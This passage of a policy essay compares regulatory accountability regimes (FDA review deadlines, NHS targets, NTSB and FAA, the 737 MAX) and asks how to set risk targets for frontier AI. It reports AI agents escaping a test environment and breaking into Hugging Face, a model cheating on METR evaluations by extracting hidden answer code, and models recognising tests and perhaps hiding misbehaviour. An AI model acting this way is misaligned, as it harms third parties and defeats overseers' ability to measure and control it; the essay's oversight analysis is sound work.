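The 2008 finding that has held up best is that decisions bunch near the deadline. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the FDA's median review times in 2025 still matched its goals, which suggests that many decisions still come close to the deadline. Some harm from last-minute approvals is plausible, but nobody has measured it reliably, and the odds ratio of 5.5 is not a sound estimate of its size. Researchers have argued over the safety record for years, but timeliness is easy to check from a table, which shows that the FDA decided 38 of 40 applications on time.

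### Why effort follows the measure

Carpenter and colleagues explain that a missed deadline can quickly cost an agency money, whereas a poor decision damages its reputation only later, if at all. This difference affects how officials behave, and it also arises with the nuclear regulator's licensing deadlines.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure makes the employee work harder at them, partly by taking effort away from the rest.

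Suppose a drug reviewer has five working days left before a deadline. She can spend each day finishing the file or checking a puzzling result in the trial data. Each extra day on a task benefits the public less than the one before, and the table gives each day's benefit in points.

| Task | First day | Second day | Third day | Fourth day | Fifth day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the file | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
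| Checking the result | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The reviewer's best plan is to spend two days on the file and three on the result, which earns 16 + 25 = 41 points. If her managers can see only the file and she cares only about pleasing them, she spends all five days on it. Her score for the file rises from 16 to 23, but her total falls to 23. Most reviewers also care about patients. If she does too, and the deadline triples the weight she gives to the file, she moves one day from the result to the file, and her total falls only to 40.

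The damage therefore depends on how strong the reward is and how much professional pride counteracts it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with weak incentives, or a fixed wage, when an important task is hard to measure. They also showed why it can help to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. An AI regulator could apply this by separating the staff who investigate dangerous capabilities from those who must issue decisions by a deadline. Otherwise the investigators may end up helping colleagues with pending decisions.

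### When the figure itself stops meaning much

In the multitask model, the measured figure stays accurate while other work suffers. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, identified a different problem in 1975 when writing about attempts to control the money supply. He observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually take it to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Before 1992, for example, a quick review might have been a sign of a strong application, but once every review has a deadline, its speed is much weaker evidence about the drug.

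*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, describes many cases of both problems under the targets set for England's National Health Service in the early 2000s. At the time, the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers of the worst-rated ones risked losing their jobs. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and some kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting that target.

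Bristol Eye Hospital shortened the wait for new patients, which counted towards a target, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. An estimated 25 or more patients lost some of their vision as a result. The hospital's reported waiting times could still have been accurate, because the target did not cover follow-up appointments.

Care appeared to get faster. The share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in mid-2004. But Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. They recommended better auditing and making it harder for managers to predict exactly how inspectors would assess them.

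The FDA has legitimate ways to gain time on a review. It can extend the deadline by three months when a company submits major new data, and issuing a complete response ends the current round. Nobody has shown that the agency falsifies its dates, but an outsider who sees only the percentage of reviews finished on time cannot tell whether it used these options for good reason or just to meet its deadlines. British regulators that report on how they enable AI innovation could have a similar problem, because products helped to market are easier to count than harms prevented.

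### What faster reviews were worth

Patients also suffer when a useful drug arrives late. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access under the user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, it attributed to the laws all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in the first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons, a loss of 56,000 life-years. Subtracting that loss from the lowest benefit estimate still leaves a gain of 124,000 life-years.

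These numbers are rough. The researchers estimated the economic gains to patients and companies and converted them into life-years, rather than counting people who survived. The estimate of harm leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. Some of the gain also came from extra reviewers funded by the fees, who might have sped up reviews even without a strict deadline.

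Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that Congress should have left the FDA as slow as it was in 1991. Faster reviews can be good for patients overall even if a few last-minute approvals are bad for them. The fees could keep funding faster reviews while the FDA had more freedom to delay doubtful cases.

The FDA's proposals for 2028 to 2032 would take a small step in this direction by letting the agency extend a review deadline once, by three months, if an inspection finds problems at a factory and the company meets officials to discuss its response (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The main review goals would otherwise stay the same (Eglovitch, *PDUFA VIII*, 2026). An outside body would assess how the FDA handles the first round of each review and look for ways to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. It would not have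 to check whether drugs approved close to a deadline later harmed more people.

Consumer groups at an April 2026 meeting raised concerns about public health outcomes and wanted independent researchers to have access to data, according to the FDA (2026). Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* explains that the FDA must send its final proposals to Congress by 15 January 2027 and that the current law expires in September 2027. Before renewing it, Congress could require the FDA to publish each drug's approval date and review deadline alongside any withdrawal or new safety warning. The numbers would be small and slow to accumulate, but both sides of the 2008 dispute could use the same records.

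## Air accident investigators and the US aviation regulator

The Bank of England has to explain itself when inflation strays too far from its target, and the FDA when it finishes too few reviews on time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces safety rules for American aircraft, airlines and pilots. It has to explain itself when it turns down advice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that investigates accidents. This kind of duty may be easier to apply to AI than a numerical target, because nobody has to agree beforehand on how many crashes are acceptable. The duty's main weakness is that the advice often comes after people have died.

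### An investigator that cannot make rules

Until 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote America's air safety rules and investigated crashes, so its investigators sometimes had to ask whether their colleagues' rules were at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress passed an act in 1974 to move the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that an investigator who may have to criticise any transport agency must be independent of all of them.

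The President appoints the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows removal only for cause, though President Trump dismissed a member in 2025. The NTSB's investigators can enter premises, examine records and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines lend them engineers, who know the aircraft best, but only the board's members decide the probable cause. Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

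The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. If it wrote rules, it would eventually have to investigate accidents they had failed to prevent. It also concentrates on safety, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally has to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. The NTSB can therefore recommend whatever would have prevented a crash, and the FAA has to justify its response.

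### Ninety days to answer

Under section 1135 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, who is responsible for the FAA, must reply formally to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days. The reply must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for any part accepted and detailed reasons for any part refused. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and its reply in a free online database. According to the FAA's *NTSB Safety Recommendations*, the recipient must say what it is doing and why, but doesn't have to do what the NTSB proposes.

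This is an act-or-explain rule. NTSB staff also assess whether the recipient's completed or planned actions are responsive, according to the agency's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*.

The NTSB also sends recommendations to companies and state governments and asks them to reply within 90 days, but section 1135 binds only the Secretary. Accepting a recommendation commits the Secretary only to starting the procedures for adopting it, so it can remain unfinished for years. A yearly report to Congress on unfinished recommendations about airlines must explain any missed date.

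By 2019 the NTSB had issued more than 14,900 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and recipients had acted favourably on over 80 per cent. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008. The figures vary so little that they are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year. The rate also counts a minor change to a manual the same as an expensive new device for every airliner, so an investigator could raise it by making less demanding recommendations.

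In 1996 Congress's audit office, the GAO, looked at the FAA alone. *Implementation of FAA Safety Recommendations* covered 256 significant recommendations from the NTSB, the GAO itself and the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The FAA had agreed with about 90 per cent of them, but the GAO found that the FAA had carried out only 64 per cent by October 1995 and often missed its own deadlines. Auditors also visited airports to check five NTSB recommendations recorded as finished, and found that four still needed work.

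NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says that completing a recommendation "usually takes several years". In 2018, for example, the NTSB asked for cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA proposed a rule in 2023, Congress ordered the change in 2024, and NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* now lists the recommendation as adopted.

### A warning device the FAA would not require

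Since 2020 most aircraft in busy American airspace have had to carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these signals and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB has urged the FAA to require ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The FAA's 2010 rule required only ADS-B Out, because the agency thought a mandate for receivers was premature. The NTSB asked again after two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

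On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from nearby aircraft, would have given the jet's pilots almost a minute's warning instead of the roughly 20 seconds they got from their existing system. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route, although its own data showed 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in just over three years.

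The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airport's helicopter traffic in March 2025, and the Secretary acted on them immediately. The recommendation to require ADS-B In took much longer to act on. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) warned that a House bill drafted in response to the crash would not carry it out. Senator Ted Cruz announced a deal between the two chambers on 17 November 2026. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the deal covers ADS-B In but that negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft.

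The FAA's refusal may have been reasonable in 2010, when receivers were new. But section 1135 does little to make a Secretary reconsider an old refusal. The yearly report to Congress need only include refusals from the preceding year, so an old one can drop out while the equipment gets cheaper and near misses accumulate. Requiring the Secretary to give fresh reasons every few years would fix that. The public record helped after the crash, because bereaved families and legislators could show that the NTSB had asked for the device and the FAA had not required it.

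### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and could activate repeatedly if that sensor gave a wrong reading.

The FAA has long authorised some employees of manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, and some people now propose similar private assessors for AI. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the unit that did this, supervised by an FAA office with just over 40 staff. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated about 87 per cent of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The FAA could not have checked every part itself, but it had to know which parts were dangerous. Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control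 system, much more powerful late in the design, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were not told. They agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered the MCAS software repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. In December its engineers estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

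The same estimate implies a much smaller risk over a few months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes means one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 were in service that winter, which gives one crash every 32 years, or about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in 19 weeks. On 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. This strongly suggests that the risk was higher than estimated, although one crash cannot prove it. The assumption about pilots is the most likely reason. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing for not properly considering how pilots would react to several alarms at once.

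China, the EU and many other governments grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The public didn't learn of the FAA's estimate until a House committee released it that December. The duty to reply had no effect between the crashes, because it applies only once the NTSB makes a recommendation, and the NTSB made its first recommendations on the MAX six months after the second crash. Under international rules, Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations and the NTSB assisted. If the FAA had been required to publish its estimate when it decided to let the aircraft keep flying, airlines and foreign regulators could have challenged the assumption about pilots in December 2018.

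Several bodies then examined the FAA:

- The House transportation committee spent 18 months on the case and found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.
- An international panel of regulators, led by a former NTSB chairman, found that the FAA had too few staff overseeing Boeing and had received information about MCAS in fragments, so it could not judge the whole system.
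- The department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA certified the MAX and supervised the work it had delegated.
- A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound.

The Secretary's committee was the most favourable to the FAA. The choice of sponsor does not fully explain the difference, because the FAA convened the international panel, which was less favourable to it. Another advantage of the House committee was that it could obtain and publish internal emails.

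Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and must review the assumptions that a critical design feature makes about pilots before it delegates the work. Managers who put improper pressure on those employees face fines. Congress also ordered outside reviews of Boeing's safety culture and of the method behind the 15-crash estimate.

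The problem continued after the law passed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight, and the NTSB later blamed Boeing's management of its factory, with the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. Transportation Today's *Democratic senators reintroduce legislation strengthening FAA’s safety management system* reports that senators have since proposed an expert panel to examine how the FAA manages safety internally.

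### Outsiders at OpenAI by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No American agency has a statutory duty to investigate such an event in the way the NTSB investigates a crash. OpenAI investigated itself, with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. It assigned its own Safety and Security Committee to oversee the review (OpenAI, 2026).

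OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood works on keeping AI systems under control. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' terms, which differ greatly from the NTSB's.

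| | NTSB after an air crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The NTSB, under a statutory duty | OpenAI |
| Subject | Anything relevant to the cause, including the regulator's conduct | The agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July |
| Evidence | Whatever investigators need, by subpoena if necessary | Records that OpenAI supplied, and interviews with staff |
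| Control of the report | The NTSB, within legal limits on trade secrets and some recordings | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| Duty to reply | The Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | Nobody |

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI did invite them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the number of agent transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They reported that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

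Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a statutory right of entry would have much less reason to worry about this, because they would not need an invitation.

The agreed scope also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the three did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm its claims. So no independent investigator examined when OpenAI should have noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board.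 The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI took a week to discover the break-in and left the prompt it had given the agents out of its report.

Some checks did not depend on OpenAI. Hugging Face had published its own technical account in July. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September and asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). He complained that the outsiders had not been able to query the main model.

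In July, METR itself had called for more extensive investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also judge whether a company's planned fixes dealt with the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

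### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a body more like the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members. It could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but it could not regulate. It would also study near misses, collect anonymous voluntary reports of them and examine failures of government oversight. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the President would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them.

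A statute would protect the board better than an executive order. The Biden administration used an executive order in 2022 to set up an earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. That board published a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft's security. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

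Markey's board would cover cyber incidents, particularly those affecting government systems and critical infrastructure. An AI model that deceived its developers during a safety test, or helped someone make a poison, might fall outside its remit. The board would also need to learn about incidents. A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require developers to report high-risk incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS.

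Neither bill is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which supporters would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised to investigate AI companies.

The NTSB can send its recommendations to a regulator that must respond, but an American AI board would have no such regulator. Congress could instead require AI developers to accept each recommendation or publish their reasons for refusing, and let the board judge the replies.

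## Trying to write a risk target for frontier AI

A legislature that wanted to judge an AI safety regulator by a number would first have to find a suitable one. Experience with inflation targets, carbon budgets and drug-review deadlines suggests four requirements:

1. Someone other than the regulator can measure it, as Britain's statistics office measures inflation.
2. The regulator can affect it. A recession helped Britain meet its first carbon budget, so the result revealed little about ministers' policies.
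3. It responds within a term of office, say five years, so that the people in charge are still there to answer for it.
4. It is hard to game, meaning that the figure cannot easily improve unless safety improves too.

Inflation meets these requirements fairly well. None of the obvious candidates for frontier AI meets all four.

| Candidate | Outsiders can measure it | Regulator can affect it | Responds within five years | Hard to game |
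|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm | Partly | Partly | Only for common harms | Mostly |
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Only what follows a crossing | Yes | No |
| Incidents and near misses | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Process targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Recorded harm

The public cares about deaths and financial losses, and a regulator could not easily hide a large number of them. Some harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, are also common enough to give a meaningful yearly figure. But deciding which cases to count is difficult. If criminals use a model to write part of the software that shuts down a hospital, a statistician has to judge whether they could have managed without the model.

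The evidence is also spread across several companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a firm such as a bank uses it. Nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system. An investigator with access to every company might establish the cause of one accident, but could not do so for thousands of frauds a year.

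For rare disasters, it takes far too long for a clean record to show that the risk is low. Suppose a disaster has the same probability, *p*, every year. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no more than 1 in 1,000, a forum needs enough disaster-free years that a higher risk would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing them. Setting 0.999ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives about 3,000 years. The same formula gives the highest risk that a shorter record cannot rule out.

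| Years without a disaster | Highest annual risk still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Few experts think the annual risk is anywhere near 26 per cent. But ten clean years are too few to show that it is much lower, so anyone who believes it is must rely on something else.

The US nuclear regulator can at least pool the experience of 95 reactors. An AI regulator could also treat each frontier model as a separate trial, and 30 models would build up 3,000 model-years in a century. But this year's models are much more capable than last year's, so the old models' safe record is weak evidence about the new ones.

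### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

If nobody can observe the risk directly, experts could try to estimate it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out the case for risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the probability and severity of harm. In one of their examples, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

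They give several reasons for wanting a risk threshold. It concerns the harm itself, whereas a limit on computing power or a model's abilities may restrict something harmless. It lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and spend its safety budget accordingly. A company that has fixed the threshold in advance also cannot decide, after seeing the estimate, that a higher risk is acceptable. Finally, a risk threshold leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

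Their main objection is that the estimates are highly unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and society's weak points. A risk threshold would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. They think a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

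Someone would also have to decide how much risk to accept, and other industries have no consistent standard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose a figure for AI. Even then, the regulator would have to say whether the figure covered total risk or only the risk that a new model adds. If only added risk counted, and a company could assume that its competitors would soon release something equally dangerous, its own model would add little risk. Every company could then use the others to justify recklessness.

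Researchers have since tried to build the estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues broke nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. They asked experts how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They also used language models to simulate experts, then combined the answers by computer.

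A simplified example shows why the results are so uncertain. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The expected damage is £10 million a year. Experts then predict that a new model will lead to 150 groups making three attempts each, with 8 per cent succeeding and each success still costing £1 million. Expected damage rises to £36 million. But if each of the four predictions could be half or double the true value, the real figure could be anywhere from about £2 million to £576 million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, though experts who share a mistaken assumption will tend to err in the same direction.

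Modellers of cybercrime can check their starting figures against thousands of real attacks, but estimates of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened depend almost entirely on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting other events) put it at 0.38 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, but between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

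Discussion does not seem to bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics to debate the question for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the worried group. If their 20 per cent were spread evenly over the rest of the century, an observer who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would still give the worried group a 49 per cent chance of being right after those ten years.

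If the target were 1 per cent, the risk would be well below it by the sceptics' estimate and 20 times the target by the other group's, so whoever chose the experts would largely decide whether the regulator had succeeded.

Outsiders can still check how someone reached an estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A legislature could require this kind of review of a regulator's estimates. The review would expose bad reasoning but would not produce a number that both sides accepted.

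### How the yardsticks failed in 2026

Testers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than the danger it poses. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

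| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If a law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, the model would have been under the limit by one method and far over it by the other two. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. It also warned against treating the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

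Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because models improved faster than it expected. It measures the length of cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the slower rate and about 34 times as long at the faster one. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat even the faster trend.

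By that point AISI's tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. Only six of them took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to limit how much text a model could process on each task, because without the limit models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon.

Another team, the safety research firm Lyptus Research, estimated that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups used different tasks and success rates, so their estimates can differ without either being wrong. But a legislature that wrote one of these figures into law would also be choosing the set of tasks used to measure it.

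The tests may also overstate what models can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's chart suggests. Testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

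Even deep access to a company may not show whether it has crossed a risk threshold. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the 2025 versions defined as making two years of progress in one, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold had apparently been crossed.

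She may be right, but a twofold speed-up is well within METR's range, and the answer also depends on which years are compared. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. According to Infobae, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers could not judge for themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

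A model that can detect a test may behave better during the test than in real use. Software in Volkswagen cars once did something similar, reducing emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model may learn this behavior in training without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated checks. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that suspicion, it sometimes misbehaved more.

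METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is a serious problem for any target based on observed misbehaviour, because a falling figure could mean either that models are safer or that they are better at hiding misbehaviour.

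### Thresholds that companies rewrite

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could choose the thresholds themselves and change them later. OpenAI's original 2023 framework listed persuasion among the main dangers, but in April 2025 the company dropped it from the categories it tracked. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

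In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude some insider threats, shortly before it released the first model under that standard. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Time magazine first reported. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

Some changes were inevitable, because the people who wrote the first policies had to guess which abilities would matter. But a company that can change a threshold just before its own model reaches it is not really bound by it. The EU's code of practice also lets developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A regulator could adapt a rule from the Climate Change Act, which bars ministers from altering a carbon budget after its period has ended. The thresholds in force when a company began training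 a model would apply to that model, and any later change would apply only to the next one.

### Incidents and near misses

Incidents happen every year, so counting them avoids the 3,000-year wait. Near misses gave the nuclear regulator useful evidence long before an accident. But the count depends on how hard people look. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023, but it used a public database that depends heavily on news reports. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

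The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, studied 24 countries for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A new regulator that created such a system would probably see the number of reported incidents rise at first. If legislators treated the rise as failure, the regulator would have a reason to discourage reports.

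It is also unclear what counts as one incident. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could count this as one incident or as one for each system the agents entered, and the choice would change the yearly total much more than most safety improvements would.

A regulator could instead report the share of serious incidents that developers discovered before anyone else did. A company cannot raise that share by keeping quiet, because the share falls when a victim or journalist uncovers an incident first. The figure would be based on few incidents and would miss any that stayed secret, but it would at least give companies a reason to look for incidents.

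### The share of models tested before release

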